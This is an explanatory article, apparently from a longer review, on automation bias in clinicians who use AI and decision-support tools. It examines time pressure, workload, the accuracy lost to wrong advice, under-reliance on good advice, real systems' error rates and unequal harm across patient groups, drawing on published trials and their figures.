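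The claim that time pressure worsens automation bias often appears in work that does not test it. *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, Lahore University of Management Sciences' public record of a trial with 44 physicians, lists time constraints and fatigue on long shifts as aggravating factors. But the trial varied only whether the LLM's advice contained planted errors.

Relying more on a good AI may be the right response to time pressure, because hurried clinicians also make more mistakes when working alone. Greater reliance is evidence of worse automation bias only if people accept more *wrong* advice, or if their answers end up further from the truth because of it. "Time pressure" also covers two situations: a short deadline for one decision, as when a scan may show a stroke, and a long list of cases with no individual deadlines. Most of the experiments are about deadlines,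 although clinicians complain mostly about long lists.

### Pathologists with ten seconds per image

The most relevant experiment is Rosbach and colleagues' tumour-cell study. In it, 28 experts, more than half with over 15 years' experience, judged 20 images, first without AI and later with it. In each round, a ten-second countdown ran for half of the images. The AI was a working model rather than a script, and it was very accurate on about half of the images but made substantial errors on the rest.

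| | No time limit | Ten-second limit |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI (percentage points) | 13.55 | 15.29 |
| Average error with AI (percentage points) | 11.74 | 12.23 |
| Negative consultations | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those consultations (percentage points) | 19.42 | 27.79 |
| Relative reliance on the AI (0 to 1) | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Regression weight on the AI's figure | 0.41 | 0.48 |
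| Regression weight on the expert's first estimate | 0.57 | 0.50 |

The AI reduced the average error by a statistically significant amount overall. The countdown worsened the experts' performance by 1.7 points when they worked alone and by only 0.5 points when they had the AI. This suggests that the AI reduced the effect of time pressure, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. The AI's overall benefit also disappears if one counts only whether answers fell on the correct side of the 25% cut-off that matters for genetic testing. When experts crossed the cut-off to agree with the AI, they corrected 29 wrong answers but changed 38 right answers to wrong ones.

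Negative consultations were equally frequent with and without the countdown, but with only 19 cases, this is weak evidence that the countdown had no effect. A rough calculation that treats the cases as independent shows that the data are compatible with anything from a fall of nearly half to a rise of about 85%.

Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made the bias more severe, though not more frequent, because the errors in negative consultations averaged 27.79 points with the countdown and 19.42 without it. They used only descriptive statistics. The errors varied widely within each group of 19, and a simple test on the published averages gives a p-value of roughly 0.2, so the result does little more than justify a larger experiment.

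The evidence for an increase in reliance is stronger (p = 0.017), but the increase was modest. The countdown raised relative reliance by 0.06, about the same as the difference associated with one step down in experience, such as from over 15 years to between 10 and 15. Part of the increase may not be deference, because a hurried first estimate is a noisier guide to what the same expert would say on a second look, and a regression gives noisier figures less weight.

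The extra reliance may also have been justified, because the best weight on advice rises as the clinician's own errors grow. If the AI was typically off by 13.55 points, the same as an unhurried expert, the formula for the best weight gives 0.50 without the countdown and 0.56 with it. If the AI was typically off by 10 or 20 points, the rise would be about 0.05. These figures depend on the formula's assumptions, and its weight is not quite the same measure as relative reliance. Still, the experts seem to have shifted towards the AI by about as much as their loss of accuracy warranted.

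In a companion analysis, *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) studied confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. They found that experts followed the AI more closely when its figure resembled their own mistaken estimate. The researchers expected time pressure to strengthen this pattern, but the pattern weakened. Experts under time pressure gave the AI more weight overall, and that weight depended less on whether the AI agreed with them. This could help when the AI is right and the expert is wrong, and hurt in the opposite case.

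The countdown created artificial pressure. Rosbach's group point out that deadlines in a pathology department come from the number of specimens, not from a time limit on each one. The experts also had no clinical background on the patients and no other views of the tissue, and nobody's life depended on their answers. Pathologists normally make this estimate at a glance, so the ten-second limit may have put less pressure on them than it would in a task that requires several sources of information.

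### Other experiments disagree

*Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (Rice, Keller and colleagues, 2009) found that people searching for targets in a drone simulation depended more on an automated aid when they had less time. Greater dependence improved performance when the aid was highly reliable and worsened it when the aid was unreliable. Rosbach's literature review cites an earlier conference paper by Rice's group, *Automation dependency and performance gains under time pressure* (2008), as further evidence of greater dependence. The benefit with a reliable aid makes sense if people otherwise reject a lot of good advice, as the clinician in the 1,000-case example did.

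In *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, Rieger and Manzey (2020) had participants screen luggage X-rays for either 4.5 or 9 seconds, with or without an automated aid. When the aid gave its advice before participants inspected the image, time pressure lowered performance both with and without the aid. When the advice came afterwards, time pressure lowered performance only without the aid. Rosbach and colleagues cite this research as a case of people relying less on automation when time is short. The performance results don't establish that, but they do count against the idea that hurried people simply defer to the aid. The aid was highly reliable, so deferring to it would have protected their accuracy when the advice came first.

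More recent work shows how easily extra mistakes made under time pressure can be misread as extra deference to a system. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 volunteers pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds. The volunteers judged whether the faces belonged to the same person, then saw the answer of a simulated recognition system that was right 92.3% of the time, and could revise their own. They switched in 17.7% of the two-second trials and 14.8% of the ten-second trials. But hurried first answers were wrong more often, so they also differed more often from the answers of a system that was usually right. The volunteers would therefore be expected to switch more often even if their attitude to the system had not changed.

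The trials in which the system was wrong are more informative. Its wrong answer reduced the volunteers' accuracy by 44% after a two-second look, 45% after five seconds and 31% after ten. This fits the standard argument, but the pattern was not statistically significant, and the system made only two errors at each time limit. Hua and colleagues also limited the time volunteers had to form a first opinion, but not the time to check the system's answer. The photographs had disappeared by the time that answer came up, and the volunteers could take as long as they liked to reply.

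### Advice before or after a first answer

The strongest laboratory evidence for the standard argument comes from *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023). Members of the public prescribed medicines to sick aliens by working through a set of logical rules. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%. Some participants saw the recommendation with the puzzle, and others saw it only after giving their own answer. In the main experiment, half of the 316 participants worked with timers on the screen, one of which suggested 60 seconds per alien. Participants scored one point for the best medicine and half a point for the second-best.

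| | No timers | Timers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI: average score | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| No AI: seconds per alien | 86 | 44 |
| Advice first: average score | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Advice first: seconds per alien | 76 | 41 |
| Advice first: over-reliance | 41% | 59% |
| Advice second: average score | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Advice second: seconds per alien | 79 | 55 |
| Advice second: over-reliance | 36% | 44% |

Over-reliance here is the share of wrong or second-best recommendations that participants agreed with. Under time pressure, it rose by 18 percentage points among people who saw the advice first, a significant increase, and by 8 points among those who answered before seeing it. Some of the rise may be coincidence, since hurried people without any AI also chose worse medicines, and someone in a rush could easily settle on the same second-best medicine the AI recommended. Coincidence is unlikely to explain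 all of it, because the increase was much larger when the advice came first.

Despite the extra over-reliance, participants who saw the advice first lost only 0.03 of a point per alien and worked almost twice as fast. At those speeds, a hurried participant would treat about 29 aliens in 20 minutes and earn roughly 22 points, while an unhurried one would treat 16 and earn 12. The hurried participant would also lose about 8 points to poor choices, compared with 4 for the unhurried one. Speed may be worth the additional errors if patients would otherwise wait for hours in an emergency department, but the error rate per patient matters more if the clinician will see everyone by the end of the day anyway.

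In an earlier experiment with 159 people, Swaroop and colleagues switched the timers on and off every five minutes and found no significant rise in over-reliance. Participants kept up the faster pace after the timers were switched off, which probably explains the result. If clinicians also keep up their pace on quiet days, a department that compares busy days with quiet ones will underestimate the effect of time pressure. However, a habit formed in minutes on a puzzle may not resemble one formed over months on a ward.

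The effect of time pressure also depends on which stage of the decision is shortened. In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (Cao, Gómez Caballero and Huang, 2023), as Swaroop's group describe it, people always answered before they saw the AI's advice. Having less time to study the problem did not consistently increase their reliance on the AI, and having less time to reconsider after the advice usually reduced it.

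People in a hurry may settle for whichever answer takes the least further work, which would explain most of these findings. When the AI's answer is on the screen from the start, as it was for Rosbach's experts in the second round, the easiest choice is to accept it, but people who have already committed to an answer and have only seconds to reconsider will find it easier to keep their own. Rieger and Manzey's first experiment is harder to explain this way, because people who saw reliable advice first should have been able to fall back on it.

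There is reasonable evidence that people facing a short deadline on a single decision rely more on advice they see at the outset. The evidence that clinicians accept wrong advice more often under time pressure is much weaker, since the clear increase comes from members of the public solving puzzles and Rosbach's experts showed no increase. The concern about urgent decisions, which also appears in the FDA's approach to medical software, is sensible as a precaution but goes beyond the clinical data.

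### A long list of cases

A heavy workload can let errors through even if it doesn't affect anyone's judgement. Suppose a careful clinician must sign off 40 AI outputs but has only 60 minutes to check them, and each check takes 3 minutes. The clinician can check 20 and must sign off the other 20 unchecked.

If the AI is wrong in 5% of cases, the 40 outputs contain two errors on average. If each check has an 80% chance of catching an error, the clinician would catch an average of 1.6 errors by checking every output, but only 0.8 by checking 20 at random. If interruptions take up 24 of the 60 minutes, the clinician has time for only 12 checks and would catch about 0.5.

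The clinician can do better by choosing which outputs to check. If the 20 riskiest cases contain three-quarters of the errors, checking those stops 1.2 errors. The clinician could instead spend 90 seconds on each of the 40 cases, which beats 20 random full checks if a quick check catches more than 40% of errors. Both options still stop fewer than the earlier 1.6 errors. In terms of the cost-of-checking inequality, each full check now takes three minutes of effort and also prevents the clinician from doing another check. More staff or fewer cases would directly increase the number of checks.

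An AI that speeds up the work could free time for checking. Saving one minute on each of the 40 cases would give the clinician 40 minutes, enough for 13 more checks, but the department may fill that time with more patients. Radiologists' workloads have grown dramatically over the past two decades, according to *Radiologist burnout*, a 2026 review, and urgent stroke and trauma scans increasingly interrupt their routine reading.

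Radiologists often read scans faster with AI, even without a deadline. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a 2025 study, the average reading time fell from 179 to 136 seconds. EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading but Not Accuracy* reports that four commercial tools saved some radiologists 6 to 17 seconds per chest X-ray without making them more accurate. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, a 2024 study, the time for two radiologists to read a mammogram fell from 21 to 13 seconds. They raised fewer false alarms with the AI, but their sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell by 7%.

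*The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists* followed 11 radiologists through four months of ordinary work, with the AI's results appearing automatically in some months and not in others. The AI shortened their readings of normal chest X-rays but not of abnormal ones. This is mostly a sensible use of attention, but it leaves less time for images in which the AI has found nothing, including those with abnormalities it has missed. In a 2026 mammography study covered by AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, readers spent less time looking at cancers that the AI had missed.

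AI can also add to the workload. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, a 2026 survey, asked 65 radiologists about software that flags bleeding in the brain. A third (22) agreed that the extra time they spent on scans with false alerts outweighed the system's benefits. Only two agreed that they trusted the AI when it conflicted with their first impression. People don't always judge their own reliance well, but these answers hardly suggest that overworked doctors defer to AI. They may have learned to distrust it because false alerts wasted their time.

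The effect of workload could therefore depend on whether the advice creates work or saves it. *Impact of Physician Patient Load on Imaging Use in the Emergency Department* (2026), which does not concern AI, raises a similar question about whether busy emergency physicians might order more scans as a shortcut to a diagnosis or fewer to move patients along. A sepsis alert means blood tests, antibiotics and paperwork, while a low risk score lets the doctor move to the next patient. One testable conjecture is that overloaded doctors dismiss the alert and accept the low score, whether or not either is correct. If so, heavy workloads would produce more omission errors from false reassurance but fewer commission errors from false alarms, and a single rate of "automation bias" would hide both changes.

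Fatigue may not have the expected effect either. In a study of more than 97,000 screening mammograms, covered by The Hospitalist, Michael Bernstein and colleagues at Brown University found that less experienced radiologists recalled more women and raised more false alarms the longer they had worked that day. When tired, these radiologists seem to become more cautious about calling an image normal. They might therefore be quicker to accept an AI's false alarm but slower to accept its false all-clear. Fatigue also differs from time pressure, since a clinician can be exhausted at the end of a quiet night shift.

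There is little direct evidence that workload makes clinicians accept more wrong AI advice. In *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI*, a 2026 interview study in cancer care, a few participants described colleagues who found it easier to click and move on than to verify a result. These are impressions of other people's behaviour, and they don't show whether the colleagues were short of time. The concern about workload rests mainly on the arithmetic of the 40 outputs, which is hard to dispute where clinicians have too little time to check them.

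A better experiment would put the time limit on a batch of cases instead of on each one, so that people could decide which cases to rush, as they do at work. *Clinically applicable histopathological diagnosis system for gastric cancer detection using deep learning*, a 2020 study, did this with trainee pathologists, who had one hour in the morning for 100 slides and unlimited time in the afternoon. But because the timed session always came first, practice and tiredness could have affected the comparison. To measure automation bias, researchers would need to randomise the order of the sessions, include wrong AI outputs, and record which cases the clinicians checked and which errors they let through.

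## How much does wrong advice lower clinicians' accuracy?

In experiments, wrong advice has lowered clinicians' accuracy by between zero and about 60 percentage points. Part of that spread comes from the choice of baseline. Suppose a doctor is right in 60% of cases alone, 80% with correct advice and 40% with wrong advice. Wrong advice lowers the doctor's accuracy by 20 points compared with working alone and by 40 points compared with having correct advice, but half of that 40-point drop is the absence of helpful advice rather than harm from wrong advice. The largest published losses come from comparing wrong advice with correct advice.

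### Where the 26% figure comes from

The often-cited finding that decision support raises the risk of a wrong decision by 26% comes from the review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt. The calculation, shown in Goddard's thesis, pools four experiments in which some participants saw a wrong computer output and others judged the same material without it.

| Experiment | Material | Made the error without the output | Made the error with it | Relative risk |
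|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hillson, 1995 | Heart tracings with case notes | 40 of 57 (70%) | 55 of 63 (87%) | 1.24 |
| Tsai, 2003 | Heart tracings | 78 of 180 (43%) | 93 of 180 (52%) | 1.19 |
| Sowan, 2006 | Infusion orders for children | 29 of 72 (40%) | 38 of 72 (53%) | 1.31 |
| Southern, 2009 | Heart tracings | 25 of 98 (26%) | 45 of 112 (40%) | 1.57 |
| Pooled | | 172 of 407 (42%) | 231 of 427 (54%) | 1.26 |

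The 26% is a relative increase and applies only when the tool's output is wrong. In absolute terms, the error rate rose by 12 percentage points, from 42% to 54%. For a tool that is wrong in 5% of cases, that would mean about 0.6 extra wrong decisions per 100 patients.

The figure also mostly reflects experiments on electrocardiograms (ECGs), the tracings of the heart's electrical activity that machines have long interpreted automatically. Hillson's and Tsai's ECG experiments together carry 77% of the weight. Sowan's experiment doesn't really concern advice. Nurses looked for mistakes in infusion orders, and missed more of them when the orders came from a computerised ordering system than when they were handwritten. The computer was presenting a prescriber's order, and nurses may simply check a tidy printout less carefully.

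Accuracy fell with wrong advice in all four experiments, though only Hillson's and Southern's results were statistically significant on their own. The pooled 95% confidence interval runs from 11% to 44%. It may be too narrow, because the calculation treats every reading as independent, although Tsai's 360 readings came from only 30 physicians. Southern's experiment best shows the possible consequences for patients. Of the 56 residents who saw a wrong reading, 17 (30%) recommended urgent revascularisation, a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, compared with 5 of the 49 (10%) who didn't see it.

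Goddard's review also found four studies that counted negative consultations, in which a right answer became wrong after the clinician sought advice. These made up 6% to 11% of all cases. In Friedman's 1999 study, doctors gained the correct diagnosis in 12% of cases and lost it in 6%. Berner's group counted 21 negative consultations in 272 cases, or 8%. In Westbrook's study, the share of correct answers rose from 29% to 50%, although 7% of cases went from right to wrong. About 28% must therefore have gone from wrong to right, four times as many. The 11% comes from McKibbon's study, in which physicians looked up answers in electronic sources they chose themselves, so it partly reflects how well doctors search.

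None of these four studies had a control group to show how often participants change their minds without advice. Goddard noted that very few healthcare studies reported how reliable the system was, so readers can't convert 6% or 11% of all cases into a rate per piece of wrong advice.

### Prescribing alerts and heart tracings

The e-prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues is better in this respect, because it had a control condition and set how often the software was wrong. The faulty software raised the share of dangerous drugs that students missed by 28.7 percentage points. A clinical pharmacist rated one of the nine planted dangers as potentially lethal, five as serious and three as significant. Interrupting the students mid-task made no detectable difference, perhaps because the half-finished order was still on the screen when they came back.

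With results for correct software, faulty software and no software, it is possible to work out how often the software could be wrong before it did more harm than good. Let G be the improvement over working alone when the advice is right, H the loss compared with working alone when it is wrong, and q the share of cases with wrong advice. The tool helps on balance when

(1 − q) × G > q × H, or q < G ÷ (G + H)

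The students made 56.5 errors per 100 scenarios without software, 13.6 with correct software and 142.1 with faulty software, counting both missed dangers and omitted safe drugs. Correct software therefore prevented 42.9 errors per 100 scenarios, and faulty software added 85.6. At those rates, students would make as many errors with the software as without it if it were wrong in about 33% of scenarios. If only missed dangers count, the figure is 59%.

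Both figures overstate the software's benefit. Every scenario contained a dangerous drug, so a correct alert always had a possible error to prevent. Most real prescriptions are safe, so the average gain per prescription is much smaller, but any prescription can trigger a false alert. The sum also counts leaving out a useful drug as heavily as prescribing a lethal one.

Evidence from real patients is older and narrower. In *Misdiagnosis of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences*, Bogun, Anh and colleagues (2004) reread 2,298 ECGs that a computer had labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. They found that the label was wrong for 442 of the ECGs, which came from 382 patients.

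The physicians who had ordered the tests failed to correct the computer's wrong diagnosis for 92 of those 382 patients (24%). As a result, 39 patients started inappropriate treatment, including drugs to control the heart rhythm and drugs to prevent clotting, which can cause serious bleeding. Ninety had unnecessary tests, and 43 received a final diagnosis of intermittent atrial fibrillation based on the misread tracing.

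These harms are real, but the computer may not have caused all 92 failures. Some physicians would have misread the same tracings without a label, as the control groups in the laboratory experiments often did. Bogun and colleagues could also find only commission errors, because they started from tracings labelled as atrial fibrillation. Bae, Lee and colleagues later had two cardiologists reread 10,279 ECGs for *Erroneous computer electrocardiogram interpretation of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences* (2012). They also looked for cases in which the software had mistaken atrial fibrillation for another rhythm, an error that a physician relying on the printout would miss.

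### Wrong suggestions on mammograms and brain scans

The most dramatic figures come from *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023). In the study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, which runs from clearly normal to highly suspicious of cancer. Each image came with a suggested category. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen them. The suggestions were all correct for the first 10 images, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

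| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly, right suggestion | Rated correctly, wrong suggestion | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, more experienced radiologists did better, but even the most experienced rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly. This is strong evidence that the suggested category heavily influenced their ratings.

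But the differences in the last column combine the harm from wrong suggestions with the benefit from right ones, and the two can't be separated because there was no round without suggestions. If the inexperienced radiologists would have rated 60% of the mammograms correctly by themselves, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by about 40 percentage points and right ones raised it by 20. The measure is also strict, because it counts a rating as wrong if it is off by one category. Radiologists treat the two lowest categories as benign and the two highest as malignant, so such an error may not change what happens to the patient. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, an October 2026 simulation with residents in breast imaging, avoided this problem by grouping categories that lead to the same management. But it counted every answer that matched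 the AI's wrong suggestion as automation bias, even though a resident could have reached the same wrong answer alone.

In another experiment, ten breast-screening readers from the UK's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI marks. Sánchez reports that, on cancers the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. This loss of 32 percentage points is close to what Lyell's students lost when no alert appeared. The two experiments have little else in common, so the match may be a coincidence, but both suggest that a missed finding can mislead people about as badly as a false alarm. The breast-screening experiment was too small to estimate the size of the effect precisely, and its images were chosen to contain many AI errors.

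False AI marks on brain scans misled inexperienced readers the most. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery that can burst) on the same 20 scans with and without AI. Where the AI had marked something harmless, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but only 7 of 30 with it. The number of unremarkable ratings fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

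The lack of effect in the top group is surprising next to Dratsch's 45.5%. One likely reason is that a mark points to a spot that an expert can inspect and dismiss, while a BI-RADS category is a conclusion about the whole image. Goddard's review describes a similar 2001 study by Moberg, in which computer marks on images caused no automation bias. Moberg attributed this to the software's false marks being unlike the false alarms that people raise themselves, which made the marks easy to disregard. Readers would find it harder to disregard an AI's errors if they resembled human ones.

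### Physicians and an LLM with planted errors

LLMs give clinicians whole lines of reasoning instead of marks or categories. For *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan in summer 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and ordinary reference sources. For half the physicians, the researchers planted clinically significant errors in the recommendations for three cases. Three other physicians, who didn't know which group an answer came from, scored the diagnoses, the evidence offered for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

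The group with error-free advice scored 84.9% on average and the group with planted errors 73.3%. This gap of 11.6 points is an average over six cases, only three of which had faulty advice. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the loss on the faulty cases was about 23 points. According to NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors, only around 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT. If the rest were unaffected, those who consulted it lost about 33 points on the faulty cases.

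This is probably the best evidence so far that an LLM's mistakes carry over into doctors' reasoning when they can choose whether to look at its output. Like the mammography experiment, though, the trial had no group that worked without AI, so the score of 73.3% might be below or above what these physicians would have achieved alone. The trial also can't show whether the course helped, since everyone had taken it. ChatGPT-4o is no longer a current model, and Qazi, Ali and colleagues have since tested a remedy with a newer one in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026).

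*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals that included an unaided baseline. Wrong AI advice pushed accuracy significantly below that baseline. Correct advice reportedly made an accurate decision ten times as probable, but that must refer to the odds, unless the professionals were right in fewer than one case in ten on their own. A tenfold increase in the odds is still a large effect. It would raise accuracy from 50% (odds of 1 to 1) to about 91% (odds of 10 to 1).

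### Would a colleague's wrong advice do the same?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the Pakistani trial shows how wrong information affects a diagnosis, whatever its source. A doctor who gets a mislabelled blood result will also reason badly from it, but that is not a bias towards laboratories. To show a bias towards automation, a trial would have to give some physicians the same planted errors from a colleague or a textbook.

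Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same incorrect advice lowered physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was attributed to an AI or to a human expert. The clinicians in Bruun's study, however, gave a prognosis more weight when they thought an algorithm had produced it. The two results are compatible if the label affects how far people move towards advice, but too little to measurably change the number of wrong diagnoses.

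The objection is a fair criticism of the term, but the practical concern largely remains. A patient who gets the wrong drug because of AI advice is no better off if a colleague's bad advice would have had the same result. A fault in a widely used model can also spread further than a consultant's mistake, which misleads only the doctors who ask that consultant. The model can mislead doctors in hundreds of hospitals in the same way on the same day. The objection should, however, affect the choice of remedy. If doctors defer to any confident source, warnings specifically about AI will miss much of the problem, and hospitals could adapt their existing practices for second opinions.

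Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu also offer a framework for when clinicians should defer to an AI, scrutinise its output or collaborate with it. This is more useful than a general instruction to be careful, because the right response depends on how well the AI performs the task and how easily a person can check the output.

Deferring makes sense if the AI is clearly more accurate than the clinician, whose corrections would introduce more errors than they removed. Scrutiny is worthwhile when a check is easy and reliable, as it is for a mark on a colonoscopy video. Collaboration suits cases in which the clinician and the AI each have information the other lacks, such as when a doctor has examined the patient and the AI has only the written notes. Open-ended diagnosis is the hardest to match to one of these approaches. As Sánchez points out, checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching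 one, so scrutiny saves little work compared with not using the AI.

Any such scheme requires someone to know which kind of case they are facing. This is hard for a doctor to judge from one patient, but a hospital that has compared the AI's record with its own clinicians' on hundreds of similar cases could judge it much better.

### Good advice that clinicians reject

Clinicians also lose accuracy by ignoring correct advice. Lyell's students missed 8.3% of the dangerous drugs because they overrode correct alerts. They commonly explained that the patient needed treatment for the condition or had been taking the medicine regularly. Lyell and colleagues concluded that some students had trouble recognising both when the software was right and when it was wrong.

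Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues found in an experiment that AI predictions did not reliably improve radiologists' diagnoses. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight relative to their own reading. They also treated its opinion as independent of theirs, although both came partly from the same features of the same image. This second mistake can lead to over-reliance, because when the AI agrees, the radiologist becomes more confident than two overlapping opinions justify.

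With LLMs, the gap between the model's performance alone and doctors' performance when using it has been even wider. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American physicians complex written cases and let half of them use GPT-4 along with their usual references. The median score was 76% for physicians with GPT-4 and 74% for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

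The trial can't show whether under-reliance explains the 16-point gap between GPT-4 alone and physicians using it. The researchers wrote the prompts when GPT-4 worked alone, but the physicians had to write their own. Some physicians may have asked a narrow question and never seen the right diagnosis. Others may have seen it and dismissed it because it contradicted their first impression. Only the second group would have rejected good advice, and nobody recorded how many physicians were in it.

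Later trials have been more favourable. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised simulation from September 2026, tested an AI that listened to the consultation and suggested diagnoses while the physician was still questioning the patient. Its review of earlier work suggests that LLMs may help more when physicians have had AI-literacy training, as the 60 physicians in *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* had, or when the workflow is built around collaboration. The simulation also found a signal of over-reliance. One would expect this if training and better integration made physicians use the AI more overall without helping them tell its good advice from its bad.

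In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), second-year medical students worked through cases with a chatbot after a lecture on the limits of AI. They improved most where they had been weakest, but did not distinguish the chatbot's helpful influence from its harmful influence.

Under-reliance also lowers the error rate at which a tool starts to do net harm, because rejecting good advice reduces G, the gain when the AI is right, in the break-even formula. Suppose an LLM lowers physicians' accuracy by 23 points when it is wrong. If it raises their accuracy by 20 points when it is right, it can be wrong in up to 47% of cases before it does net harm. If it raises their accuracy by only 2 points, the limit is 8%. So the same model could help in one hospital and do harm in another where doctors are just as easily misled but take less of its good advice.

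### How often are real systems wrong?

Experiments usually contain far more wrong advice than a good product would give. In the mammography study, the suggestions were wrong for 30% of the test images. In the Pakistani trial, half of the LLM recommendations shown to one group contained planted errors. The prescribing software was wrong in half of the scenarios where the students had access to it.

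Actual AI error rates vary widely. M3 Global Research reports a Harvard study in which OpenAI's o1-preview gave the correct diagnosis, or something close to it, in about 80% of cases, more often than the physicians did. The cases included the records of 76 patients from a Boston emergency department. An AI that misses 20% of difficult diagnoses is wrong less than half as often as the one in the trial. Current models should do better, since o1-preview dates from 2024.

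Some systems in routine use have had much higher error rates than those planted in experiments. Sánchez recounts an outside evaluation of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals had installed before anyone tested it independently. Across 38,455 hospital stays, the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. The ECG software in Bogun's study was far more reliable, with 19% of its atrial fibrillation labels wrong.

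A high rate of planted errors distorts the results in two ways. First, it exaggerates the total harm. If inexperienced radiologists always responded to wrong suggestions as they did in Dratsch's study, an AI that was wrong in 30% of cases would lead them to rate 18 fewer mammograms per 100 correctly than if its suggestions were always right. At an error rate of 2%, the difference would be 1.2. Second, frequent errors make people more cautious, so radiologists who had worked for months with the more accurate AI might follow its rare mistakes even more readily. Researchers can correct for the first distortion with simple arithmetic. Correcting for the second requires an experiment long enough for trust to build up, and ten correct suggestions at the start are hardly enough.

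### Net effects in routine care

Trials in ordinary practice avoid artificial error rates, because the AI makes its usual mistakes and clinicians respond as they usually do. The largest is MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomised about 106,000 women to breast screening with AI support or to standard reading by two radiologists. According to Sánchez's review, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and had 44% less reading to do.

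MASAI also counted interval cancers, which are found between screenings. Cancers that readers missed because the AI hadn't marked them should appear in this count. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The difference isn't statistically significant, but the result makes it unlikely that reliance on the AI caused a large net increase in missed cancers. Readers may still have missed some women's cancers because of a reassuring AI result, while a larger number of other women benefited.

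Software that marks polyps on live colonoscopy video has shown a similar benefit. In a trial with 685 patients, it raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, from 40.4% to 54.8%. In another trial with 1,058 patients, the share rose from 20.3% to 29.1%. Neither trial measured cancers or deaths, and much of the gain in the first came from small growths.

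These are some of AI's best results in medicine, and they come from tasks in which a clinician can check a mark by looking at it. The gains from decision support in general are smaller. *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care*, a summary by the NHS's Specialist Pharmacy Service, covers a review of 108 controlled studies with 1.2 million participants. Most systems produced small to moderate improvements in the care they targeted, such as whether patients got a recommended test or drug, and the studies that measured patients' health found only small changes. A modest rate of wrong advice could cancel much of a benefit this small.

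None of these trials can show how often clinicians followed the AI when it was wrong, and researchers can't plant errors in the care of real patients. A hospital could instead hide the AI's output at random in a small share of cases until the clinician had recorded a decision. Once the true diagnoses were known, it could take the cases the AI got wrong and compare the clinicians who saw the output before deciding with those who didn't. For a tool that is wrong 2% of the time, 10,000 cases would contain about 200 errors. If the hospital hid the output in a tenth of cases, only about 20 of those errors would be in the comparison group, so several hospitals would probably need to pool their data to get a reliable answer.

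## Which patients are harmed most?

Even if clinicians treat an AI's advice the same way for every patient, they will do more harm to the patients for whom it is wrong more often. Suppose a model errs in 4% of cases in one group and 12% in another, and clinicians accept 30% of its wrong outputs in both. Per 1,000 patients, the model makes 40 errors in the first group and 120 in the second, so clinicians make 12 wrong decisions in the first and 36 in the second.

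Overall accuracy can hide this difference when the second group is small. If that group makes up 50 of a hospital's 1,000 patients, the model makes 38 errors among the other 950 and 6 among the 50, for an overall accuracy of 95.6%. Even a clinician who noticed every error would find most of them in the larger group, and might never suspect that the smaller group faced three times the risk.

The same tool can also help one group and harm the other. The LLM in the earlier example raised physicians' accuracy by 2 points when it was right and lowered it by 23 points when it was wrong. It would raise accuracy by 1 point in the first group and lower it by 1 point in the second, but the hospital's average would still improve by 0.9 points.

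This assumes that clinicians accept wrong outputs equally often in both groups. They would have to accept only 10% of wrong outputs in the second group to bring its wrong decisions down to 12. If they knew less about those patients and accepted 50%, wrong decisions would rise to 60.

### Biased advice in mental health emergencies

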